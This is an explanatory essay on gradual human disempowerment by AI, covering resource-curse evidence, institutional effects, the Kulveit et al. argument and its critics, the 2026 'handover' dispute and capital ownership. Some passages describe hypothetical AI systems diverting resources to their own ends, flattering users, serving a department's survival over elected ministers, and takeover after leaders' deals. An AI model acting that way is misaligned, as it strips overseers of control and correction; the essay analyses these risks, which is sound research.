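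Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, answered with the same data. They had two main criticisms:

- Haber and Menaldo's country-by-country study had no control group. Many oil states did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but states without oil moved further and faster.
- The long series mixed two different periods. Until the 1960s, a handful of international companies took most of the profit from oil outside the West. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

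When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980, they found no strong evidence that oil harmed democracy before that date and clear evidence that it did afterward. After the change, dictatorships without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of those with it. The size of the effect is much less certain. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point on a 100-point scale if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Ross was defending his own earlier claim, but he and Andersen used their opponents' data and kept their control variables.

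O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy and freedom. Latin America is a particular problem for the theory that oil hinders democracy. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by Thad Dunning showing that the region's oil-rich countries were more democratic on average than their neighbours. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point out that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and that long-standing dictatorships in Indonesia and Mexico ended while those countries were major oil producers.

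The narrower claim that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer has held up best, and *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013) finds robust evidence for it. That is different from turning democracies into dictatorships, and Andersen and Ross cite studies in which oil income has no average effect on countries that are already democratic.

If Andersen and Ross are right, oil began to help dictators stay in power only once the state collected the profits. Profits from AI now go mostly to private companies, much as oil profits did before the 1970s. A government that taxed or took over those profits, even to share them, would gain the kind of income that has helped autocrats.

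### Norway, Alaska and Botswana

*Natural Resources*, van der Ploeg's (2011) survey of the economics, opens with the question of why some resource-rich places have avoided the resource curse, and names Norway and Botswana as successes. A common answer is that they had working institutions before the money arrived.

Norway had been a stable democracy for decades when it found oil, with an active press and little corruption. It now gets about 30% of state revenue from oil, yet Ross saw no damage to democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

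Alaska is a closer test of the link between taxation and representation. It repealed its personal income tax in 1980, soon after oil began to flow through its pipeline, and its elections continued as before. But Alaska does not control the federal courts or army, so a governor with plenty of oil money had little chance of becoming a dictator.

Botswana shows that a country can stay democratic after finding mineral wealth without being rich first. It was very poor at independence in 1966, and prospectors found diamonds there the following year. In Ross's data, its mineral exports equal 35% of its economy, the highest figure for any country. Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson gave part of the credit for Botswana's success to institutions older than colonial rule, including public assemblies where people could criticise their chiefs. Voters always had the right to remove their government,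 but they first did so in 2024, during a slump in the diamond trade. The party that had governed until then lost the election and handed over power.

Three successes are weak evidence on their own, because anyone can pick them after the fact. In 2019, Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti studied a wider set of oil discoveries and found the same pattern. Most countries became less democratic after a discovery, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

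Even dictators with similar resource income treat their citizens differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which led Oman's rulers to win support by providing public services. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would protect people in an AI economy, because cheap surveillance and armed drones could make revolts hopeless. If so, people could no longer secure good treatment the way Omanis did, and only Norway's way would remain.

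### Larger organisations, fewer people

The Nobel laureate economist Roger Myerson worries that AI could weaken democratic institutions as well as change what governments want. *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Myerson, 2026) begins with a division between workers that the covid-19 pandemic made visible. "Networkers" could work from home because their jobs consisted of receiving information, judging it and sending instructions or advice to others, while "caretakers" had to be physically present. Many of the people who guide large organisations are networkers, and their emails and documents are the kind of material developers use to train AI.

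Earlier motors replaced muscle, and electric communication made human judgment useful over longer distances, so offices filled with educated people. Myerson suggests that this growing middle class may have helped democracy spread. AI could reverse this shift by sending people back to local physical work. It would also make administration cheaper, so larger companies and government departments could operate with fewer people directing them.

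Replacing government administrators with AI would matter even if everyone found another job. A minister who needs fifty administrators instead of ten thousand has fewer who may object, and can choose those fifty for loyalty. AI can also record what only people on the spot used to know, which removes a practical reason for leaving decisions to local managers.

Myerson's remedy is to strengthen the local foundations of political institutions. He has long argued that local democracy sustains national democracy, and he repeats the point in the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Conversation with Roger Myerson* (2025). In his earlier work on federalism, he attributes this to competition. A mayor who governs well can become a credible candidate for national office, so national leaders face rivals they did not appoint. Local government would also keep more decisions close to the caretakers who remain.

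If AI profits arise in a few places and the national government collects the tax, towns will depend on national grants. A mayor is a weak rival to the national government if it can cut the town's budget. Elected local governments would need their own revenue, or a share of national revenue that ministers cannot withdraw at will.

Myerson also suggests taxing AI to subsidise human education, because people may stop investing in skills that employers no longer reward. Voters would have to insist on this spending once education no longer brought in extra tax revenue.

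### Who still understands how things work

Voters can hold a government to account only if they can tell good policies from bad ones, and they learn some of what this takes through their work. *The Division of Understanding* (Bonomi, 2026) models this connection mathematically, using a port as an example. A customs specialist knows about inspections and a terminal operator knows about loading ships, while a few coordinators know how inspections, berths and inland transport fit together. When the government proposes to expand the port, the coordinators can judge the plan better than the specialists can.

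In the model, two candidates compete for office, and each works harder to design good policies if voters understand those policies better. But firms pay for knowledge only as far as it helps production. Employers gain nothing by training a customs officer to be a better voter, so the market can produce workers who are too specialised for democracy to work well.

AI's effect on how well workers understand policy depends on whose work it does. In a hypothetical workforce of 80 specialists who each understand 30% of what matters in a complex policy and 20 coordinators who each understand 80%, average understanding is 40%. Suppose AI does the work of 20 of these people, and they move into the jobs that remain. If AI replaces specialists, coordinators become a quarter of the workforce and average understanding rises to 42.5%. If it replaces the coordinators, everyone is a specialist and the average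 falls to 30%. Output grows by 25% in both cases, so firms have no reason to prefer replacing specialists, and they will automate coordination if that saves even slightly more labour.

Unequal understanding also affects how spending is distributed, because politicians spend more on groups whose votes respond to spending. In Bonomi's model, each group's share per person is proportional to its understanding, so the coordinators in the example would receive almost three times as much per person as the specialists. Giving informed people more votes would improve policy but could therefore make its benefits more unequal. Bonomi finds that teaching specialists about matters outside their jobs can be the better remedy.

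The evidence for the model is still thin. Bonomi cites a Dutch survey in which workers answered questions about family policy more accurately when the subject was close to their occupation, but he notes that this does not show that jobs cause the difference. He also assumes that every displaced worker finds other work, so the model does not cover an economy in which AI does nearly everything. People may also learn about policy in other ways. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) thinks citizens could use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and against their earlier statements. Checking these claims now takes time and expertise.

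Better-informed voters still need institutions through which they can act. Evidence from oil-producing countries suggests that income that does not depend on citizens gives a government less reason to serve them, though how far it acts on this depends on its existing institutions. Norway gained such income, but its people went on working as officials, engineers and teachers, and the state still needed them for most of its revenue and all of its administration. With AI, a country could gain the new income and lose many of those jobs in the same years, so even a well-governed democracy can learn less from Norway than it might hope.

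## Whether people can lose influence without any takeover

People who lose one kind of leverage can try to use another. If the mill town's residents can no longer strike, they can elect a council that taxes the mill, and if the council ignores them, they can try to win over public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues argue that all these kinds of leverage could fail at about the same time, even if no AI system plots against people and nobody sets out to seize power. Critics accept much of this argument, but some doubt that owners and political leaders would lose power along with everyone else.

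### The argument in six claims

The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line through explicit control and through implicit leverage.
3. If the systems rely less on human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
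4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect each other, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. Therefore, if several systems drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence what happens. In the end they may be unable to feed or protect themselves.

The third premise concerns what would happen if institutions relied less on people, but it is not a reason to expect that they would. The argument works only if competition is that reason. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the five premises, because all of them could be true while a few hundred owners and officials kept control of everything. Most of the dispute is about this missing step.

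Earlier writers had described parts of the idea, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that one way humanity could lose its future is slowly, as evolutionary pressures erode its core values. In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, warned of a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure. For example, a police force might reduce reported crimes without making anyone safer. In 2023 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described automated companies that prefer to trade with each other because it is faster. Once these companies can supply one another with everything they need, they have no commercial reason to protect people as workers or customers.

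### Competition, spread and shifted burdens

Suppose a mill's owner insists that a human manager approve every purchase of wood pulp. A rival mill lets its AI system buy within seconds of a price change, pays less and undercuts the first mill. Managers may be reluctant to replace themselves with AI, but a board can replace them, and investors can move their money to companies whose boards have done so. Human experts also take years to train, while a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing. Firms that employ people must also pay payroll taxes and follow minimum wage and safety rules, few of which have an equivalent for AI.

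States face similar pressure from military and economic rivals. Rulers have a further reason to prefer AI officials if they can control them, because such officials would not build their own followings or refuse orders for reasons of conscience. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 study of competition between states by MacInnes and colleagues, who wrote that under such conditions "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

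Limits on firms can survive competition. Rich countries have banned child labour and limited working hours, and their firms survived, partly because the same law bound every competitor in the market. Such rules are harder to keep when they cost more or when rivals abroad can ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to serve mainly as stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the more firms gain by evading it, and the strongest economies might be those whose people have the least say.

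Influence in one system can bring influence in another, whether or not people benefit. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to shape the law and public attitudes to smoking. A company that had replaced its staff with AI could similarly use its profits to lobby against rules on automation, then spend some of the resulting profit on more lobbying.

People could try to use a system that still serves them to repair one that does not. But this moves the burden onto the first system, as would happen if the mill's residents came to rely on payments from the state.

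### Culture as a worked case

All three steps apply to culture, by which Kulveit and colleagues mean beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. They treat ideas as competing to spread. Until now, ideas have needed people to hold them and pass them on, so those that helped the people who adopted them, such as recipes and crafts, have tended to spread. Harmful ideas spread too, but one that ruined a community usually disappeared along with it.

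AI systems could remove this limit, since they can write, recommend and even read for each other. Ideas might then spread among AI systems regardless of their effects on people, including ideologies that no human community could follow and survive.

Competition would push people towards an AI-made culture even if they disliked it. A magazine that refuses to use AI has higher costs and cannot tailor its articles to each reader. Someone who avoids AI tools may miss much of what their friends discuss. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the courts, which most people can deal with only through a lawyer.

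The effects could then spread to politics. If popular media constantly present AI as wiser than people, more voters may approve of letting it make decisions, and those decisions may put more AI into the media. People could ask the state to regulate AI-made content, but that would give the government more control over what citizens hear about it. They could instead ask for more direct democracy, but that would also make the government more responsive to any changes AI-made media have caused in public opinion.

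A pattern of behaviour can pass from one AI model to another without any developer wanting it to. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users shared the conversations, newspapers reported them, and the text ended up in the training data of later AI models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. Sydney did little harm, and much of its spread was due to people who found it entertaining.

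### Evidence for the premises

The first two premises have the most support, since strikes, tax revolts and elections have repeatedly changed what firms and governments do. Kulveit and colleagues also cite a US labour share that stayed near 60% for over a century as a sign that the economy runs mainly on human work. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure has fallen to a record low, so the economy may already depend on workers less than the paper implies, though the labour share measures this dependence only roughly.

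Evidence for the third premise is mixed. Oil income seems to help dictators stay in power, but it has not clearly damaged established democracies. The premise is conjecture for culture, because no society has had a culture made mostly by machines. The fourth and fifth premises describe things that companies demonstrably do, such as designing addictive products and lobbying, but nobody has shown that these effects are strong enough to overwhelm the laws, customs and competitors that hold them back.

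The conclusion is a forecast, and Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how strong any of the pressures are. They do propose some measures that could test it. Researchers could track AI's share of economic output as a category separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the proportion of popular content that people create. They could also use the complexity of new laws as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them. These figures would show how far institutions still depend on people, but influence is harder to measure, because a company could let AI make nearly all its decisions and still do what its shareholders want.

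### Would owners and leaders lose power too?

The most detailed published criticism is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes he wrote after a couple of days with the paper. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks the convincing versions of the argument either require misaligned AI or end with power concentrated in a few people. He guesses that a world where alignment is solved and all humans still lose power is a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also asks why systems that serve people now would not reinforce each other to keep doing so.

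Davidson's first objection is that people will still own capital even if nobody earns a wage, and AI advisers can invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition between copies would push those wages down towards the cost of the compute they run on, leaving the systems little to spend. Governments could tax away more than half of anything they earned above that cost. One reply was that, by the same reasoning, companies could never grow, since competition also pushes their revenue down towards their costs. On this view, some AI-run businesses would earn more than they spent and reinvest the difference. Davidson accepted that AI wages would probably not fall all the way to the cost of compute.

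Kulveit answered that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that receiving income is different from controlling it. His example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from the customs collectors of the 13th century. Medieval kings could strongly influence the charges and spend the proceeds, but the present king can do neither. Davidson objected that everyone's income already depends on the state. Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud replied that a worker whose savings are stolen can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve.

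Duvenaud also pointed out that, when he wrote, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice. Ordinary savers could therefore miss most of the gains from AI, but the same rules would keep AI systems from investing too, so the gains would not necessarily go to them. Davidson concluded that such rules would concentrate wealth among the people allowed to invest, which seems right.

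Davidson's second objection is that people with money would still decide which culture succeeds, because they would be the customers. People who fell for addictive or harmful content would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. Kulveit thinks culture largely creates the preferences that customers act on. He claims that people in India and Pakistan with almost no money run anonymous accounts that influence right-wing debate in the United States, and even the opinions of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer. Davidson replies that people would own the AI systems that produce culture. But owners may not use that control to protect anyone. Duvenaud notes that people already produce clickbait for profit, and he expects companies with AI to compete at making more of it.

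They also disagree about how quickly culture could change. Davidson observes that large changes often happen as an older generation dies, so they would happen more slowly if people lived much longer. One reply is that old people lose most of their influence well before they die, once they have left work and lost touch with decision-makers, and that AI could put almost everyone in that position.

The third objection concerns leaders. Davidson finds it hard to see how the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of a few AI companies could all lose power if they had truthful AI to warn them. There are few of them, they deal with each other repeatedly, and AI could help them reach agreements.

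Kulveit thinks whether people can lose influence without a takeover depends on whom the AI serves. He expects a government department's AI to serve the department, including its rules and its interest in surviving, and the person nominally in charge might only approve what it does. He thinks that if the AI obeyed the president personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship, and officials and citizens would resist. Davidson asked why the people in office would not notice the problem and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state would not pursue the state's official purpose of protecting its people.

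An AI system that refuses a minister's improper order protects the public. But if it follows the department's existing rules too rigidly, it could also obstruct a newly elected minister who has promised to change them.

David Krueger, who also co-wrote the paper, doubts that foresight would be enough. A leader might knowingly accept a deal that makes him "rich and powerful for the next hundred years", after which the AI takes over. Everyone who accepts such a deal gains power now, so those who refuse fall behind and may have to accept one too. Leaders who want to cooperate must also agree on how to divide the gains, and there may be no obviously fair way to do it. Davidson replied that the leader could choose an AI that would go on representing his interests. Krueger's deeper worry is that such an AI might perform much worse than a less reliable one, and competition would then stop people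 from using it even though they knew how to build it.

### Would people take an AI's advice?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a similar objection in an online exchange with defenders of the paper. He argued that if developers can, at little extra cost, make an AI system that does what a particular person wants, then shareholders, directors and ministers could ask it whether a plan would leave them powerless and choose a different plan if it would. Wanting to keep their own power would be enough reason to do this, even if they didn't care about humanity or cooperate with anyone. Greenblatt does worry that a few people could use AI to take power from everyone else.

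One answer was that the adviser might not be free to help. It might tell a citizen that people are losing influence and that the remedy is massive government reform, but then refuse to say how to achieve it because its overseers work for the government.

People may also ignore good advice, or never ask for it. A reply to Davidson pointed out that political leaders regularly appoint bad advisers, a pattern that the researcher Steven Byrnes calls "conservation of wisdom". An AI that gives people what they want does not supply the judgement they lack. It also may not help if only some governments use AI well. If half of all governments let their AI systems negotiate a treaty to slow a dangerous race and the other half refuse, the race continues.

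Another reply used a simple model. Two teams, each made up of people and AI, compete for a week, and only the more powerful team survives. Team A tells its AI to gain as much power as possible. Team B tells its AI to do the same while keeping its people in charge. Team A wins because it has fewer constraints, but its people have lost control.

Greenblatt disputed how much the constraint would cost. If alignment is solved, B's AI can pursue power just as hard as A's and leave its people to decide how to use what it wins. If alignment is not solved, B has to stop and work on it. He supposed that B's starting position could be anything from three months behind A to three months ahead, that the work takes one month, and that it has a 50% chance of success. B stays in front only if it began more than a month ahead, which happens one time in three. Its chance of winning with AI it can trust is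 therefore

1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6

Without the delay, B would win half the time. The drop to one in six is severe, but Greenblatt thinks a failure to solve alignment would cause it, and that the paper's account of gradual disempowerment does not describe it well.

Whether people lose influence depends largely on whether keeping them in charge shrinks firms once or slows their growth every year. Suppose two groups of firms start at equal size, and only one keeps people in charge. If that group loses a tenth of its size once and both then grow at the same rate, it keeps 47% of the combined total permanently. If it instead grows 15% a year while the other grows 20%, its share falls to 40% after ten years and 22% after thirty. Developing a reliable AI system might be a one-time expense, but waiting for people to understand each decision slows growth continually, and does so more as AI gets faster.

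### How kings lost their power

A commenter on Davidson's notes disputed the comparison with kings, arguing that force played a large part in the decline of royal power. Charles I of England defied Parliament and was beheaded. James II tried again, and his opponents replaced him with a king who accepted tighter limits. The American colonies broke away by force, and Louis XVI of France was executed. Later British monarchs gave up their remaining powers peacefully, but they had seen what could happen to kings who refused. The equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover in some countries, followed by surrender in others, which is much closer to the usual picture of an AI takeover.

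This seems right about the decisive moments, though not about everything that followed. No British monarch has vetoed a bill since 1708, and the veto faded through disuse, without another revolution. Kings also lost their fights partly because they needed money and soldiers that other people controlled. By analogy, owners and ministers would be in danger if they came to depend on AI systems they could no longer overrule or replace.

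Ideas also played a part. The French court read Voltaire, whose wit made his criticism hard to ignore, and some aristocrats came to believe that they should have less power. AI-made culture could persuade people to give up power in a similar way. But few royalists could write as well as Voltaire, whereas advanced AI could make good writing cheap. If groups that favour human control paid for only 1% of the AI systems producing content, their work might still be about as engaging as everyone else's.

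### AI that is only roughly reliable

Davidson also built the strongest version of the argument he could and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, around 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs, and hundreds of other firms sell products based on their models. The AI systems do not seek power, but they use some of the resources they handle for their own ends. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down the problem. People who object use AI less, earn less and become a shrinking minority. Eventually, more than 99% of what the AI systems produce could go to things that no human values.

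He still thinks an outcome this extreme is unlikely, partly because this middling kind of AI might not last. If the systems are not hostile, people can set millions of them to work on alignment, and each improvement should help with the next. He also thinks that a slow process leaves time to respond, and that researchers should give priority to sudden dangers, which people may get no second chance to fix.

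Krueger replied that the danger only has to be plausible enough to be worth considering, even if other dangers are more likely. Davidson qualified his wording in response. Krueger also argued that relying on misalignment hardly weakens the argument, because today's AI systems are not aligned.

Another commenter linked the two risks, arguing that while people remain economically indispensable, even a badly misaligned system has a reason to keep them alive, and even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large part of their population. If that is correct, losing this leverage makes every other AI failure more dangerous, however likely it is to remove everyone from power by itself.

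### Would handing over decisions be a loss?

Davidson objects to the assumption that losing control to AI would be bad. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an AI system that shared their aims could pursue those aims better than they can. He compares insisting that humans decide to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions, and thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand over control to AI that is truly aligned.

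In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's view that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, they could ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo doubts anyone could ever establish that an AI was so benevolent. She also asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would have agreed to it.

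Her question about democracy would remain even if the AI made excellent decisions. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means nobody else has uncontrolled power to interfere in a person's life. By this definition, a slave whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could give one at any time. The mill town's residents are in a milder version of this position because they depend on the owner's payments.

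John Danaher, a philosopher of law, writes about what he calls algocracy, or rule by algorithm. He argues that public decisions are legitimate partly because the people they affect can understand them and take part in making them. A system that nobody can understand may produce better results and still lack this kind of legitimacy.

Neither argument rules out using AI in government. For Pettit, power does not dominate people if they effectively control how others use it, so an AI system that citizens could correct or dismiss might pass his test. Danaher's requirement is also a matter of degree, since few citizens understand how their tax office works today. People who live under a dictator have little self-government to lose and might reasonably prefer a reliable AI, though they would have no way to remove it if it turned out to be worse.

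### The public dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, executives at leading AI companies argued publicly over this question. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. Critics of this view warned that it could lead people to forfeit free will.

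Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said that "life-critical, safety-critical cases" should go to AI, that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first, and that AI systems might one day lead research and direct human scientists. In a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

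Leaders of rival companies publicly took the opposite side, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. In a lecture at Harvard in October, later published as *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had used that name for the view that AI will sideline humans. He said that people in the industry share this view because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

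Amodei rejected the report the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying he does not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it is "absurd to suggest that I do". He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination. In his view, the report confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Anthropic told Axios that it trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its story.

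Commentators disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that his post did not address his previous remarks on the subject. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

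Most of the remarks Mills collected concern particular kinds of work, which fits Amodei's distinction. The passage about distributing resources comes closer to government, but Amodei offered it as one possibility, not a recommendation. These remarks don't establish what his employees think, or what any of the companies would do with a superintelligent system. Mowshowitz argues that AI companies know a handover is unpopular but have no better plan, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence at all.

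### Decisions that people can take back

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks leaves out whether people can reverse the decision to use AI. A delegation is revocable if people can notice that something is wrong, can take the task back, and have someone else who can do it. For example, a driver who lets a car steer itself can revoke that decision if they can take back the wheel. A country that gave an AI system control of its army might not be able to take back control, because the army could stop anyone who tried.

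Many small, revocable decisions can also add up to one that people cannot revoke. One hospital that lets AI plan its operations can go back to human planners if the system fails. But if every hospital has relied on AI planning for twenty years, there may be no human planners left to hire. Gradual disempowerment could happen this way even if people only ever gave AI separate tasks.

If a city can reverse a decision to let AI run a service, it needs less confidence that the AI is reliable. Suppose a city rates its water service at 80 points when people run it. A reliable AI would raise this to 100, while an unreliable one that the city could not replace would reduce it to 0. Handing over the service permanently makes sense only if the city is more than 80% sure that the AI is reliable. Now suppose the city keeps trained staff in reserve, which lowers the score by 5 points either way, and has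 a 90% chance of noticing a failure in time to bring them back. It then needs to be only about 46% sure. People who disagree about how reliable the AI is could therefore agree to try it, as long as the decision could be reversed.

The reserve might not last, because by the same numbers, dismissing its staff looks like the better choice once the city is more than 93% sure of the AI. The city could easily become that confident after a few years of good service, even if the AI had never faced a serious drought or a cyberattack. A private water company competing for the contract would have a reason to dismiss the staff even sooner, because it would pay for them every year, while the city's residents would bear much of the harm from a failure.

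## Private ownership of capital

Private ownership needs fewer new laws than most other proposals for keeping people in charge. People who no longer earned wages would live on shares, land and other assets, as many retirees do. They would influence companies by voting their shares and choosing where to invest. If the mill town's residents owned the mill, its profits would replace their pay, and they could vote on how much water it took from the river.

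Most retirees, however, saved for decades out of their wages. Somebody who turns 18 after wages have collapsed can get capital only by inheritance or as a gift. A household would also need $1 million to draw $40,000 a year without running down its savings, assuming a 4% return after inflation.

### Income without control

A shareholder's income depends on a fairly short chain of events. The company makes a profit, the directors decide how much of it to pay out, and the shareholder collects a dividend or sells the share for more than it cost. Influencing the company takes more steps. Shareholders elect directors, who appoint the managers who run the company. Someone with a few shares has to win over many other shareholders to elect a director, and the directors they elect must then understand the business well enough to overrule its managers.

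Anthropic separated income from control when it went public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies file before such a sale, sets out five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the total |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the total |
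| T | A trust whose trustees have no financial stake (one share) | No | Elects most of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | Yes | None, unless the law requires them |

The public can buy only Class A shares. Anthropic warns in the filing that these shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Their votes matter if most of the founders cannot agree, because the Class F share then votes the way the Class A votes split. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust.

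Class A shareholders have a claim on Anthropic's profits. About 17 billion shares carry that claim, so someone with 100 shares would receive about $100 of every $17 billion paid in dividends, on the same terms as a founder.

Anthropic also sold $26 billion of Class N shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA (Anthropic, 2026). These shares have no votes, but the buyers can probably influence Anthropic more than Class A shareholders can, because they supply chips and computing that Anthropic needs. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Workers have been able to influence their employers for the same reason, since employers needed their labor.

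Shares with unequal voting rights are becoming common. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Investors have not obviously lost money as a result. Since 1980, newly listed technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have lagged by 2.4 points. A saver who cares only about income therefore has little reason to insist on a vote.

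### How landowners lost their position

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) argues that people would lose economic power even if they owned all the capital at the start and nobody took it by force. He cites the landed aristocracy as a precedent. Before the industrial revolution, landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics, and they had the kind of money needed to build the new factories, canals and railways. Yet within one or two centuries they had lost most of their influence, violently in some countries and peacefully in others.

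Landowners fell behind partly because factories earned more than farmland and were easier to expand. An industrialist could borrow a little, buy one factory and reinvest the profits until he was richer than the local lord. A landowner might have kept up by selling land and buying a piece of every new business, but most of the growth came from new firms, many of which needed little outside money. Millidge thinks savers have the same problem today, because index funds, which buy shares across a whole market, mostly hold established companies and miss the start-ups.

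Landowners also knew less about industry than about farming. They could charge a tenant farmer almost everything above a bare living because they could predict what a field would yield. But they could not predict what a factory on the same land would earn. The industrialist could estimate this better, and so kept the earnings left after rent. Millidge expects independent AI systems to keep some of the value they create for the same reason, and then to reinvest it.

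Even a small leak of this kind adds up. If owners lose 1% of their share of the economy to newcomers in each round of investment, they have about half of it left after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks real leaks are far larger, and guesses that established owners now capture less than half of new value. Faster growth would shorten each round.

The calculation depends on wealth moving only from people to the newcomers. If people also regained 4% of the newcomers' share in each round, for example by renting them land or taxing them, the human share would settle at 80%. Millidge expects governments to pass some of the surplus on to people, and he thinks human political power would outlast human economic power.

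English history only partly supports his account. England had no revolution in this period, and some of its landowners profited greatly from coal, canals and city rents. Others suffered when cheap grain from overseas pushed down farm rents from the 1870s. Parliament also weakened landowners by raising death duties in 1894 and, in 1911, ending the House of Lords' power to block budgets after the Lords had rejected one that taxed land. So the decline of the aristocracy can't show how much power owners would lose through competition alone.

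### Could AI look after the owners' money?

Davidson replies to arguments like this that people could have AI systems invest for them. A reader made the point more strongly in the comments on *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an online repost of the essay. The reader argued that people with competitive AI that was truly aligned with them would know as much as any rival. The reader compared them to aristocrats who owned a share of the capital and also had the same share of industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer.

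This would address the owners' ignorance, which several of Millidge's reasons depend on, but it would not help people who had nothing to invest or could not legally buy the best assets.

Shareholders also receive most of companies' after-tax profits, even though few have any influence over managers. Managers can take some of the profits through high pay, but at a large company this is usually a small share. Millidge acknowledges that owners can prevent the worst abuses. His point about managers therefore gives more reason to expect owners to lose influence than to lose income.

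Readers also disagreed about what happened to the aristocrats. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average. Others replied that people notice the families that kept their money and forget the rest. One quoted an estimate of 3 to 4 million nobles among Europe's 170 to 190 million people in the 18th century, or about 2%, and doubted that nearly as many people live off land today. A count of what became of these families would settle the point better than a few well-known examples. Millidge accepts that many descendants live better than their ancestors did, with modern medicine and easier travel, and he thinks the same could happen to people in an AI economy, which would make their disempowerment relative.

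### When a small share grows faster

Suppose one group owns 99% of all wealth and earns 5% a year, while another owns 1% and earns 20%. Both reinvest everything. The two groups are equally rich when

99 × 1.05ᵗ = 1 × 1.20ᵗ

which gives t = ln 99 / ln(1.20/1.05), or about 34 years.

| Years | First group's share of wealth | First group's wealth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 |
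| 10 | 96% | 1.6 times |
| 20 | 87% | 2.7 times |
| 30 | 64% | 4.3 times |
| 40 | 32% | 7.0 times |
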